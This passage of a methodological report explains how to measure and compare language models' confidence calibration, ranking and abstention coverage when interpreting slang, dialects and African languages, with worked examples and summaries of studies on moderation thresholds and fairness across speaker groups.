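Six right readings and four wrong ones make 24 pairs. The right reading has higher confidence in 12 of them, the two are tied in 10, and the wrong reading has higher confidence in 2. Each tie counts as half, so AUROC is (12 + 5) ÷ 24, or 0.71.

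Suppose a second model gives the same ten readings, each with a confidence of 0.6. Six of the ten are right, so its calibration error is zero. But all ten confidences are tied, so its AUROC is 0.5, and a moderator with time to check only four of the readings would have to pick them at random. The table adds a third model, whose confidences are the first model's, rescaled.

| Confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
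|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or 0.6, as in the list of readings | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| 0.6 for every reading | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 instead of 0.9, and 0.4 instead of 0.6 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.71 |

Rescaling works perfectly here because the new numbers came from the same ten readings. A real tester would choose them on one set of passages and check them on another. The Brier score is the only one of the three that puts the models in a sensible order, because it rewards both calibration and ranking. It also depends on how hard the test is, so Brier scores from different sets of passages aren't comparable.

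Ten readings are enough to show the arithmetic but far too few to test a model. If a model's real accuracy at a confidence of 0.8 is exactly 80%, a group of five such readings will contain exactly four correct ones only 41% of the time. The rest of the time, a perfectly calibrated model will appear miscalibrated.

### An early test on indirect hate speech

*Don't Go To Extremes* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) applied all three methods and all three scores to hate speech that contains no hateful words. Of the early tests, it is the closest to the problem of indirect speech. The models were LLaMA 2 7B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mixtral 8x7B, all from 2023 or earlier and much weaker than those of late 2026.

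The statements came from three existing datasets: 1,200 from Latent Hatred, 1,200 from SBIC and 260 from ToxiGen. Half of each set was hateful, and the researchers removed anything with profanity. ToxiGen was the easiest. Its harmless statements often didn't involve a sensitive topic, whereas a harmless one from Latent Hatred might be a news headline about vandals attacking a Black woman's home. LLaMA 2 and Mixtral often flagged such statements as hateful.

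The researchers asked about each statement in five ways, such as a plain yes-or-no question, a choice between A and B, and a sentence with a blank to fill with "hateful" or "neutral". The agreement score was the share of the five answers that matched, and the token probability was the average across the five.

| Model and method | AUROC, Latent Hatred | AUROC, SBIC | AUROC, ToxiGen | ECE, Latent Hatred | ECE, SBIC | ECE, ToxiGen |
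|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2, stated | 0.565 | 0.586 | 0.769 | 0.081 | 0.057 | 0.181 |
| LLaMA 2, agreement | 0.589 | 0.660 | 0.727 | 0.174 | 0.103 | 0.029 |
| LLaMA 2, token | 0.637 | 0.749 | 0.889 | 0.154 | 0.094 | 0.041 |
| GPT-3.5, stated | 0.580 | 0.627 | 0.788 | 0.054 | 0.085 | 0.144 |
| GPT-3.5, agreement | 0.575 | 0.671 | 0.704 | 0.170 | 0.070 | 0.035 |
| GPT-3.5, token | 0.667 | 0.858 | 0.959 | 0.151 | 0.067 | 0.045 |
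| Mixtral, stated | 0.500 | 0.501 | 0.495 | 0.080 | 0.162 | 0.162 |
| Mixtral, agreement | 0.532 | 0.716 | 0.732 | 0.213 | 0.112 | 0.093 |
| Mixtral, token | 0.645 | 0.762 | 0.909 | 0.048 | 0.066 | 0.220 |

Token probability ranked answers best for every model and dataset. But its AUROC was only 0.64 to 0.67 on Latent Hatred, compared with 0.89 to 0.96 on ToxiGen, so it was least useful on the statements that most needed a warning. (The paper's appendix gives 0.710 instead of 0.645 for Mixtral on Latent Hatred, which would not change this conclusion.) Mixtral's stated confidence was no better than chance on any dataset.

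The calibration errors are less informative, because each method's confidence stayed in much the same range however hard the dataset was, somewhat like the invented model that gave every reading a confidence of 0.6. LLaMA 2 and GPT-3.5 mostly gave their answer tokens a probability above 0.9, while Mixtral's were mostly between 0.5 and 0.7. Stated confidence was typically between 0.7 and 0.8. For GPT-3.5, this happened to be close to its accuracy on Latent Hatred, where the error was 0.054, but too low for its near-perfect answers on ToxiGen, where the error was 0.144. Agreement was usually high, so its error was larger on Latent Hatred (0.170) than on ToxiGen (0.035).

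The Brier scores on Latent Hatred ranged from 0.213 to 0.316. A model that gave every answer a confidence of 0.5 would have scored 0.25, and three of the nine combinations did worse.

Some of the clustering may come from models copying the prompts, which contained six worked examples with stated confidences of 60%, 70% or 90%, averaging 73%. A tester should therefore leave example confidences out of the prompt or spread them over the whole scale. Agreement among five answers can only be 3/5, 4/5 or 5/5, which creates many ties. Raising the number of answers from 3 to 13 improved the AUROC of agreement, though not to the level of token probability.

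Some newer small models also give probabilities clustered at the extremes. *Language, Culture, and Ideology* (2025) had Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3 4B and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model judge whether political tweets were offensive. The token probability of "offensive" was above 0.95 or at most 0.05 in 84% of cases, and the models leaned strongly towards "offensive" whichever political persona they were told to adopt.

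### What newer models do

The closest recent work is Selvaganapathy and Nasim's *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit* (2026), which tested how well models detect explicit and implicit hate speech while playing political personas. The models were so overconfident throughout that their reports of their own certainty were unreliable. They also all had critical failures with nuanced language such as irony. Models with ordinary safety training were right 69.0% of the time, and "uncensored" models, which have little of it, were right 64.1% of the time. The gap was much larger in the 2025 preprint by Selvaganapathy and Nasim, at 78.7% and 64.1%. At any of these accuracies, a model that routinely stated 90% confidence would be overconfident by more than 10 points.

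Tests on other subjects suggest that difficulty is part of the cause. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, on several sets of questions, such as science trivia, reading comprehension and logic puzzles. The models stated an average confidence of 88% and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, as people are.

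The researchers also asked models to guess the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and minimum age, because life tables give the true probability that a guess will fall within a certain range. When the guess had to be within a year, the models stated 34% confidence, but the real chance was about 10%. One explanation is that confidence falls less than accuracy as questions get harder. If so, a model that is well calibrated on ordinary English will tend to be overconfident on unfamiliar slang, even without a bias specific to slang.

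ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested newer models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, and one human volunteer answered the same questions with internet access and a minute for each. The table shows the volunteer and five of the 15 models.

| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 |
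| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 |
| GPT-5 (standard) | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 |

Guessing at random among the four options and giving 25% confidence each time would score 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse. Larger models generally scored better than smaller ones of the same generation, but newer models weren't always better than older ones.

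A quarter of the questions were "unknowable", such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. The better models mostly gave 25% confidence on these, so they evidently recognised that they were guessing. This is encouraging for tests of missing context, but the missing information is obvious in the kiosk question and harder to notice in the gym post, which gives no hint that there is a dance contest on Friday.

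The latest figures differ widely between leading developers. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models that answer questions by gathering evidence. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was clean and mildly overconfident when it was buried. On another test, described in *Behold Mythos!*, Fable 5 ranked first for recalling facts but 15th for avoiding wrong answers when it could have refused or admitted ignorance. Both companies have since released stronger models.

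Of these tests, only those on hate speech and offensive tweets involved interpreting what someone meant. A tester who wants to know whether a current model's confidence falls on drill lyrics or queer slang will have to measure it.

### Scoring a reading in the model's own words

Most of these scores require each answer to be marked either right or wrong, but a free-text interpretation can be partly right. It can also be right in many wordings. "They'll win the contest" and "they'll outdance everyone" are both acceptable readings of the gym post, but a program that looks for matching words would reject one of them.

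One solution is to split the model's interpretation into claims and mark each one. Suppose the model writes, "A dance crew is boasting that it will outdance everyone in the gym on Friday, and that the audience will stay to the end."

| Claim | Confidence | Insiders' mark |
|---|---|---|
| The post is about a dance contest on Friday | 0.9 | Right |
| "Burning that gym down" means outdancing everyone | 0.9 | Right |
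| "Nobody walks out" means that the audience will stay | 0.9 | Wrong (it comes from the crew's opening song) |
| The post is not a threat | 0.9 | Right |

The tester can then use each claim as an item when calculating ECE, the Brier score and AUROC. The model's confidence in the whole reading should usually be lower than its confidence in each part. If each of the four claims has a 90% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance that all four are right is about 66%. If the errors are related, that chance can be anywhere from 60% to 90%.

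Claims about one passage tend to be right or wrong together, so fifty passages with four claims each provide less evidence than two hundred passages with one claim each. A model can also score well by making only safe claims, such as "the post mentions a gym". The answer key should list the claims a good reading must include, and the tester should report how many the model left out. The tester should also score the claim about the threat separately, because people would use it to decide whether to call the police.

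Zhou, Medina and Chawla describe earlier systems that split long factual answers into claims and check each one by web search. A search can confirm a song's date, but it usually can't establish what a particular dancer meant. The tester needs the writer's explanation or insiders' judgement for that.

Insiders can also grade the reading as a whole. This works better for puns and tone, where a reading may get the parts right and still miss the joke. The tester should first remove the confidence score and any hedging words so that a confident tone doesn't influence the grade.

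Grading thousands of answers this way is expensive. Zhou, Medina and Chawla had GPT-4.1 mini decide whether each answer meant the same as the key. A model can do this for slang if the key explains the meaning fully, but it may favor a fluent wrong answer when it misreads the slang in the same way. Insiders should therefore regrade a random sample of both the answers the model accepted and those it rejected.

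To measure agreement among free-text answers, the tester must also group them by meaning before counting them. If seven of ten answers describe a contest in different words and three describe arson, the confidence in the contest reading is 0.7. If the tester counted wordings instead, ten different sentences would look like complete uncertainty.

Hedged answers also need a scoring rule, because a model that writes "this could be a threat, a joke or a quotation" has included the right reading whichever of the three it is. The tester can ask the model for its best reading and any alternatives, each with a probability, and require that the probabilities add up to no more than 1. The model then loses marks for spreading its confidence over readings that no insider would accept. When the answer key records several valid readings, the tester should compare the model's probabilities with the share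 of insiders who chose each reading.

### What hedging words tell a reader

Users mostly see a model's confidence expressed in words like "probably" and "it seems", not numbers. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson et al., 2025) reviews how people use and understand such words. In earlier studies, people took "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of about 42%. They also took it to mean a higher probability when the outcome was more serious, such as deafness compared with insomnia. A moderator may therefore read "it's possible that this is a threat" as a stronger statement than "it's possible that this is a joke", even if the model gives both a probability of 0.4.

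People hedge to express doubt, but also to be polite, especially to someone of higher status, and a model trained on their writing may have picked up the habit. Confident wording is also an unreliable sign that an answer is right. Ulmer and colleagues cite a March 2025 study by the Columbia Journalism Review, in which ChatGPT had to identify the sources of extracts from news articles. It was wrong 67% of the time, hedged in only 7.5% of its responses and never declined to answer. Even if every hedged answer had been wrong, only about 11% of the wrong answers would have been hedged.

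A tester can check whether a model's hedges are informative by comparing how often it hedges on wrong and right readings. If it hedges on 25% of its wrong readings and 20% of its right ones, treating a hedge as low confidence and no hedge as high confidence gives an AUROC of 0.525, barely better than chance. The tester can also remove any numbers from the model's explanations and ask readers how likely each interpretation seems. If the model's stated confidence averages 0.6 and the readers' estimates average 0.85, the wording conveys more confidence than the model stated.

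According to the research that Ulmer and colleagues review, confident speakers are persuasive at first but lose credibility when they turn out to be wrong, while people who hedge keep more of their listeners' trust. Confident speakers lose credibility only if listeners discover the mistake. A moderator who deletes a post rarely learns what its writer meant, so a model that misreads slang confidently may keep its credibility for a long time.

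Numbers are clearer than hedging words, though they can look more precise than the model is. People usually understand round numbers as approximate, so "probably a boast, about 60%" is better than "possibly a boast" or "62.4%".

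## Comparing confidence between groups of speakers

Good calibration over a whole test can hide overconfidence on one group of speakers. A pooled calibration error can also mislead anyone who tries to correct it. Suppose a model interprets 100 posts in standard English and 100 in a dialect, and gives every interpretation a confidence of 0.8. It gets 80 of the standard English posts right but only 55 of the dialect posts.

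| Posts | Confidence | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 0.8 | 0.675 | 0.125 |
| Standard English | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Dialect | 0.8 | 0.55 | 0.25 |

The pooled error does not match either group's error. A platform that relied on it might lower every confidence score to 0.675, the overall accuracy. The pooled error would then be zero, but the model would be underconfident by 0.125 on standard English and still overconfident by 0.125 on the dialect.

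A pooled AUROC can be just as misleading. Suppose a second model has the same accuracy but gives every standard English reading a confidence of 0.8 and every dialect reading 0.55. It is perfectly calibrated in both groups, and its pooled AUROC is 0.64. Within each group, all the confidences are tied, so AUROC is 0.5. The pooled score is above chance only because the model is less confident on dialect. A moderator could not use these confidences to tell the 45 misread dialect posts from the dialect posts the model read correctly.

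Testers should score each group separately, but a model can look badly calibrated on a small group by chance. If a perfectly calibrated model gives every reading a confidence of 0.8, the measured gap between its confidence and its accuracy will average about 0.01 on 1,000 posts and about 0.045 on 50. To compare the groups fairly, a tester can draw repeated samples of 50 from the larger group.

### Few direct tests on English dialects

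Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, measured calibration on one English dialect. They asked 22 models to identify dialect features in 266 examples of Indian English. One was Jev, a commercial "decision model" that chooses from a fixed list of answers and returns a probability for each.

Jev's calibration error on the dialect task was 0.063, compared with a median of 0.157 on seven other tasks with short texts, although the researchers had expected it to be worse calibrated on dialect. The next best of the 22 models had an error of 0.181 on the dialect task. But Jev was overconfident when judging empathy in conversations. It gave 78% of the items a confidence of at least 0.9 and was right on only 38% of those.

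A model can name a feature of Indian English without understanding the sentence, and Ibrahim and Zaki had no standard English versions to compare. No published test appears to compare how well calibrated a model is when it interprets an English dialect and when it interprets the same content in standard English, though a limited search could have missed one. The closest evidence comes from comparisons between languages.

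### Sixteen African languages and English

In *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, St John Grimbly compared English with 16 African languages, including Swahili, Ewe and Wolof. The main test had 500 multiple-choice exam questions that professionals had translated from English. Seven models of up to 32 billion parameters answered them, and Grimbly measured each model's confidence as the probability of the answer token.

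AUROC was 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages, where the models were also about half as accurate. The models' confidence may be a poorer guide to whether an answer is correct in these languages, or the AUROC may be lower because the models found the questions harder, since confidence tends to rank answers less well on hard questions in any language.

Lower accuracy alone can't explain the gap, which stayed the same when Grimbly discarded correct English answers at random until the accuracies matched. Two other adjustments used the difficulty of each English question, measured by how often other models got it wrong. One difficulty score came from 5,226 models on a public leaderboard.

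| English questions used | African AUROC minus English AUROC |
|---|---|
| All questions | −0.22 |
| Only the hardest, until English accuracy matches African accuracy | Close to 0 |
| All questions, compared at equal English difficulty | −0.12 to −0.20 |

The gap almost disappears when the African languages are compared with only the hardest English questions, because the models' confidence separates right from wrong answers poorly on those too. English AUROC was just 0.54 on the hardest tenth. Calibration error in the African languages was 0.19 higher than on all English questions but 0.09 lower than on the hardest ones, many of which the models answered confidently and wrongly.

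To compare the groups at equal English difficulty, Grimbly sorted the questions into ten difficulty levels, calculated AUROC for both groups at each level, and averaged the results. Between 54% and 91% of the AUROC gap between the groups remained.

Neither adjustment establishes the cause. The first compares ordinary Swahili questions with the hardest English ones, and a model may fail on the Swahili because it doesn't understand the language but on the English because a wrong answer is tempting. Similar AUROCs therefore don't show that its confidence works equally well in both languages.

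The models' accuracy on a question in English poorly predicted their accuracy on it in the African languages (the correlation was 0.35), which undermines the second adjustment's assumption that a question that is easy in English is also easy in Swahili. Even on the easiest 40% of the English questions, the models were 46 to 56 percentage points less accurate in the African languages. The AUROC gap was large where the accuracy gap was large, and near zero where accuracy was equal. But accuracy was equal only where the models were close to guessing in both languages, and confidence can do little to separate right answers from wrong ones when a model is guessing. To separate the explanations, a tester would need questions that a model answers with equal accuracy in both languages, well above chance.

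Larger models may not close the gap. From the 1.5-billion- to the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, accuracy rose from 55% to 82% in English but only from 30% to 39% in the African languages. The AUROC gap was wider at 32 billion parameters than at 7 billion. The leading models of late 2026 are far more capable than these and may behave differently.

### What carries over to dialects

African American English (AAE) is much closer to standard English than Swahili is, so the size of these gaps doesn't carry over to AAE. In *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025), models lost 7 to 20 points of accuracy, far less than half, when exam questions they had answered correctly in standard English were put into AAE or Singaporean English. Exam questions also test knowledge more than interpretation.

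Differences in difficulty also affect comparisons of AUROC. If a model's AUROC is 0.80 on standard English posts and 0.70 on AAE posts, the gap may exist because the AAE posts contain more jokes or leave out more context. Testers should report both the raw gap and the gap adjusted for difficulty, and explain how they measured difficulty.

Difficulty in standard English is a poor measure for this purpose. "He is usually in his office by 7:30" is easy, and if a model has trouble with "He be in his office by 7:30", that is the weakness the test should detect. A better measure would be how often insiders misread the dialect version, since a post that also confuses them is probably hard for any reader.

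### How much a model can answer at the same risk

To decide how many posts it can safely leave to a model, a platform needs to know the model's coverage, which is the share of cases it answers, and its selective risk, which is the error rate on those cases. AUROC measures neither. A model that answers only when it is most confident has low coverage. It also has low selective risk if its confidence usually ranks right answers above wrong ones.

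Grimbly combines the two in a measure called coverage-to-match-risk. The tester first finds the model's error rate in English when it answers everything. The measure is the largest share of questions in the other language that the model can answer, starting with the most confident, without exceeding that rate:

coverage-to-match-risk = largest coverage at which selective risk in the other language ≤ error rate on all English questions

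Suppose a model misreads 20% of standard English posts. It also reads ten dialect posts, listed here from its most confident reading to its least.

| Posts answered | Latest reading | Errors so far | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | Right | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | Wrong | 1 | 33% |
| 4 | Right | 1 | 25% |
| 5 | Right | 1 | 20% |
| 6 | Wrong | 2 | 33% |
| 7 | Wrong | 3 | 43% |
| 8 | Right | 3 | 38% |
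| 9 | Wrong | 4 | 44% |
| 10 | Wrong | 5 | 50% |

The model can answer five of the ten posts at a 20% error rate, so its coverage-to-match-risk is 50%. The error rate passes 20% at the third post but comes back down, so the tester has to check the whole list. A perfect ranking would put all five right readings first. The model could then answer a sixth post with an error rate of 17%, but a seventh would raise the rate to 29%. The best possible coverage is therefore 60%, one post more than the model's actual ranking allows. No ranking could add the other 40%, because the model misreads too many posts.

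Across the seven models, coverage-to-match-risk averaged 7.6% in the African languages. A perfect ranking of the same answers would have raised it to 50.8%, so low accuracy and poor ranking each caused about half of the shortfall from English, which is 100% by definition. Swahili was highest, at about 20%, and most of the languages were below 10%.

These figures are somewhat optimistic, because the tester picks the cutoff after seeing which answers are right. A platform would have to choose its cutoff on one set of posts and then apply it to new ones.

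### How abstention can widen a gap

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found that letting a model abstain often helps least in the groups where it makes the most mistakes. They tested image classifiers and an early language model, BERT, on five datasets. In one, BERT had to decide how two sentences were logically related. They grouped the sentence pairs by the right answer and by whether the pair contained a negation such as "no". When BERT answered everything, it was right on 65% of the worst group and 77% of the next worst. When it answered only the half it was most confident about, it was right on 75% and 95%, so the gap between the two groups grew from 12 percentage points to 20.

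When a model had to identify the hair colour of celebrities in photographs, letting it abstain lowered its accuracy in the group where it did worst. In that group, the model was wrong more often when it was more confident.

Jones and colleagues explain these results with the margin of each answer, which is the model's confidence, counted as positive if the answer is right and negative if it is wrong. A margin of 0 means the model can't choose between two answers. A model abstains on the answers with margins closest to 0. Suppose that each group's margins follow a bell curve of the same width, and that the model abstains whenever the margin is within one standard deviation of 0.

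| Accuracy when the model answers everything | Share it still answers | Accuracy on those |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 47% | 93% |
| 55% | 32% | 59% |
| 40% | 33% | 32% |

With the accuracies from the start of this section, abstention widens the accuracy gap from 25 points to about 34. It also leaves the dialect group with fewer automatic answers. Jones and colleagues prove that with margins like these, a stricter threshold always raises accuracy in a group that starts above 50% and lowers it in a group that starts below.

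Real margins are often less regular, but dialect can produce the confident errors that cause the problem, as it did for the disinformation detectors in *DIA-HARM*.

The researchers also tried a training method that focuses on whichever group the model handles worst. Accuracy became much more similar across groups, and abstention then improved it at similar rates for all of them. This suggests that developers should improve accuracy on dialect before relying on abstention. But the method needs training data with each example labeled by group, and few collections of dialect text have these labels.

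### One threshold in 51 languages

*One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested recent decision models from OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity. Each model was given the same 1,000 voice assistant requests in 51 languages and had to work out what the user wanted. The system acted on an answer if its probability was at least 0.9 and otherwise passed the request to a person.

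OpenAI's model correctly interpreted "hey siri what's the time" in English, Swahili and Javanese. It gave its answers probabilities of 0.98, 0.52 and 0.30, so only the English speaker would have got an automatic reply.

| | OpenAI | Microsoft | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| English requests handled automatically | 59% | 75% | 78% |
| Swahili requests handled automatically | 36% | 41% | 48% |
| Average English lead on requests answered correctly in both languages | 11.2 points | 11.7 points | 8.6 points |

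Calibration error did not reveal this for OpenAI's model. It differed from the English figure by at most 1.8 points in any language, while coverage differed by up to 32 points. A model can be well calibrated in two languages and still give high-confidence answers much less often in one of them, so a tester should report each group's coverage at the confidence threshold the platform will use.

Most of the requests were translations from English, so they might have sounded unnatural. To check this, Yao and colleagues used 622 requests that speakers of 16 African languages had written themselves, with English versions by human translators. The English lead was larger, at 25 to 33 points.

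Here the usual mistake was too much caution, since at most 8.2% of the automatic answers were wrong in any language. *DIA-HARM* found confident errors instead, so a tester can't assume which way a model will fail on an unfamiliar variety.

### Equalized coverage

A model could also give several readings when it is unsure. Romano, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *With Malice Towards None*, propose a rule for this called equalized coverage, under which the model's set of possible answers must contain the truth equally often for every group. "Coverage" has a different meaning here from the share of cases a model answers. For a target of 90%, the rule is:

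probability that the set contains the right reading, given the speaker's group ≥ 0.9, for every group

Romano and colleagues developed their method for predicting numbers, such as a student's future grades, but it extends to categories. Suppose a tester has 99 labelled posts in a dialect. The tester scores each post as 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct reading, sorts the scores from lowest to highest, and takes the 90th as a cutoff. For each new post, the model lists every reading whose score, calculated the same way, is no higher than the cutoff. The tester repeats the process for standard English, which gets its own cutoff.

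The guarantee holds however weak the model is, as long as the new posts resemble the labelled ones, but a weaker model produces longer lists. It might list one reading for most standard English posts and two for the gym post, "a threat of arson" and "a boast about a dance contest". Longer lists for one group truthfully show that the model interprets that group's posts less well. Romano and colleagues suggest collecting more data when the ranges for one group are wider.

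A platform can act automatically only when the model's list of possible readings contains just one. When Yao and colleagues used a separate cutoff for each language with OpenAI's model, the lists contained the right answer about 90% of the time in every language. But the gap between English and the lowest language in the share of lists with a single answer grew to 51 percentage points, from 30 with a shared cutoff. Part of that increase came from rounding in the model's probabilities.

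Another rule would require equal coverage among cases with the same true answer, such as harmless posts in each dialect. According to *Equal Opportunity of Coverage in Fair Regression* (2023), this rule is generally incompatible with equalized coverage. Suppose a model's lists contain the right reading for 95% of harmless posts and 60% of threats, whatever the dialect. If 10% of posts in one group and 30% in another are threats, overall coverage is 91.5% for the first group and 84.5% for the second. The model satisfies the new rule but not equalized coverage. For moderation, reporting coverage separately for harmless posts and threats seems sensible, because errors on them harm different people.

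### When a passage names an identity

Confidence can also shift when a passage merely mentions a group. *Calibrated?* (Testoni and Calixto, 2026) took 2,364 questions from US medical licensing exams and added one sentence about the patient, such as "The patient identifies as homosexual", that was not meant to affect the answer. Nine models each answered every version ten times. A model's confidence was 1 if all ten of its answers agreed, and lower the more they differed.

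Adding "homosexual" to the question lowered accuracy by an average of 2.7 percentage points and confidence by 2.2. Adding "heterosexual" lowered them by 1.2 and 0.9, so perhaps almost half of the effect came from adding any such sentence. The study did not test an unrelated sentence as a control.

A fall in confidence is useful if it reflects a fall in accuracy, but confidence often fell too little. The Brier score worsened for all nine models when the patient was homosexual. GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy fell by 3.1 points, but its confidence fell by only 0.1 points. The accuracy of GPT-5.1, the best of the nine, fell by 1.4 points, and by 3.8 when it had to answer without a list of options. In one case, it correctly attributed a patient's kidney failure to liver disease, but when told that the patient was homosexual, it switched to a kidney disease associated with HIV and remained highly confident.

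Sabir, Kängsepp and Sharma (2026), in *The Confidence Trap*, found that calibration can differ even between "he" and "she". They measured which pronoun six small models preferred in sentences about people's jobs. On one dataset, Qwen2.5-7B had a calibration error of 0.052 when it preferred the male pronoun and 0.162 when it preferred the female one. On another, the error was higher for the male pronoun, at 0.259 compared with 0.121 for the female one.

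The study counted an answer as right if it matched people's judgement of the stereotype, so a well-calibrated model was one whose confidence matched how often it reproduced stereotypes. The results are more useful as a warning about method. Sabir and colleagues propose averaging the errors for the two pronouns into one score, which was 0.107 for Qwen on the first dataset. A model with an error of 0.107 for both pronouns would get the same score, so testers should always publish the separate figures.

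### Repairs that keep the ranking and repairs that change it

The easiest fix is to rescale each group's confidences separately, using labelled readings from that group. For the model at the start of this section, this would lower the confidence on dialect posts from 0.8 to 0.55 and bring the calibration error in both groups to zero. But all 100 dialect readings would still have the same confidence.

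Rescaling confidence readings without changing their order changes neither AUROC nor coverage-to-match-risk. After rescaling, the model could still answer only five of the ten dialect posts in the earlier table at a 20% error rate. When Grimbly rescaled each African language separately, calibration error fell from 0.43 to about 0.05, but coverage at the English error rate stayed at 7.5% on held-out questions.

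Rescaling still matters if a platform uses one threshold for everyone. For example, a platform might let the model act without human review whenever its confidence is at least 0.7. Before rescaling, the model would act on all 100 dialect posts and make 45 mistakes. After rescaling, it would act on none, so human reviewers would have to read all 100.

A repair can raise coverage without adding errors only if it improves the ranking or the accuracy. In *Beyond the Final Layer*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) improved the ranking by measuring confidence at earlier layers of the model. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and normally only the last one produces probabilities for the next token. The researchers computed these probabilities at earlier layers as well, and recorded the probability that each layer gave to the model's eventual answer.

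Calibration was best at the last layer in English but somewhat earlier in most other languages, from about layer 24 of 32 in LLaMA3. The researchers suggest that training focused on English fits the last layers to English at the expense of other languages. For each language, they therefore averaged the probabilities from the layers that were better calibrated than the last one.

| Model, on exam questions | AUROC, last layer | AUROC, averaged layers | Calibration error, last layer | Calibration error, averaged layers |
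|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Aya | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.24 | 0.11 |

Temperature scaling, a common form of rescaling, left LLaMA3's AUROC at 0.64. Averaging layers did not improve Aya's ranking here, and on a reading test it lowered Aya's AUROC from 0.73 to 0.70. Zhou and colleagues don't report coverage at a fixed error rate. A higher AUROC may not raise that coverage much, because coverage at a strict error rate depends mostly on the order of the few most confident answers. The method requires access to the model's internal activity. A dialect also may not behave like a separate language.

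Translating the input into English can improve accuracy and ranking. For the African languages in Grimbly's study, it raised accuracy by 9 points and AUROC by 0.06. In the study by Yao and colleagues, translation reduced the English lead to between 0.8 and 1.4 points on requests answered correctly in both languages.

Translating a dialect passage is riskier. If the translator turns "He be in his office by 7:30" into "He was in his office by 7:30", the new sentence is clear but wrong. The model's confidence could rise because the mistranslation removes the dialect form that might have lowered it.

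### Separate thresholds for each dialect

A shared threshold can expose some groups to more mistakes. In a small trial, Yao and colleagues set a threshold to keep errors in English within 5%, but the error rate exceeded 5% in 12 of 51 languages and reached 11% in Albanian. A platform could instead set a separate threshold for each dialect, aiming for the same error rate in all of them.

When separate thresholds are set to equalize error rates, the model answers fewer posts in a dialect where it is less accurate or ranks its readings less well. With thresholds aimed at a 5% error rate in every language, the three decision models handled a share of English requests that was 17 to 19 percentage points higher than the average for the other languages. After translation, the gap was 7 to 14 points. Equalizing both error and coverage here would require improving the model in the weaker languages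 or deliberately answering fewer requests in English.

Whether that is fair depends on what happens to the other posts. If reviewers who know the dialect read them promptly, its speakers may be better off than people whose posts only a model reads. If the reviewers don't know the dialect, they may repeat the model's mistakes after a delay, and strangers will have read more of one community's private messages. For moderation, equal error rates seem the better aim, because wrongly deleting a post or reporting its writer to the police usually does more harm than a delay.

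Separate thresholds also require many labelled passages. To be 90% sure that the error rate above a threshold is no more than 5%, a tester needs at least 45 readings above it without a single mistake, since 0.95⁴⁵ is just under 0.10. With one mistake, the tester needs 77. If only 40% of readings clear the threshold, the tester needs about 113 labelled passages to get 45 readings above it.

Yao and colleagues found that real models need more labels. With 300 labels per language, a statistical test could certify a threshold in 63% of trials for Microsoft's model, 55% for Perplexity's and 11% for OpenAI's. Without certification, thresholds chosen to meet the 5% target missed it on new requests about half the time. Insiders would have to supply several hundred labels for each dialect, and do so again whenever the platform changed the model or the question.

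The system must also identify the dialect of each text. Users can choose Swahili from a menu, but few would declare that they write in AAE, so the system would have to infer it. *DialectLLM* (2026) found that even Claude Opus 4.1 had difficulty identifying English dialects. Many people also mix AAE and standard English in a single post. Inferring who writes in AAE also comes close to inferring who is Black, which raises the same privacy problem as inferring who is gay.

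Basing the threshold on the passage would probably be more workable. If tests show that a model often misreads habitual "be", the platform can require higher confidence for any post that contains it, whoever wrote the post. This doesn't require guessing anyone's race, and it also works for mixed posts. The rule would miss forms that nobody had tested, and it would still send more AAE posts than standard English ones to reviewers. The platform could measure that difference using posts from volunteers who have said how they speak.

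## Deciding when the model should abstain, and training it to

A platform can let a model act on posts when its confidence is above some threshold and send the rest to a person. It must choose the threshold based on how much harm a wrong answer does and the downsides of not answering.

### The cost rule

Suppose that a wrong answer costs *E*, abstaining costs *A* and a right answer costs nothing. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, giving it costs (1 − *p*) × *E* on average. The model should answer only when this is less than *A*:

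(1 − *p*) × *E* < *A*, or *p* > 1 − *A*/*E*

A user might see "She ate" under a video and ask what it means. A wrong explanation would cause a little confusion (*E* = 2), and the user would have to look it up if the model gave no explanation (*A* = 1). The threshold is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5, so the model should give any explanation that is more likely right than wrong.

Now suppose a school asks whether the gym post ("We're burning that gym down Friday. Nobody walks out.") is a threat. A false accusation could bring the police (*E* = 20), while abstaining takes a few minutes of a staff member's time (*A* = 1). The threshold is 1 − 1/20 = 0.95. These values are invented, and a false arrest may be far worse than ten bad explanations of slang. With *E* = 200, the threshold would be 0.995. A tester would need 460 readings above that threshold without a mistake to be 90% sure that the error rate there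 was at most 0.5%.

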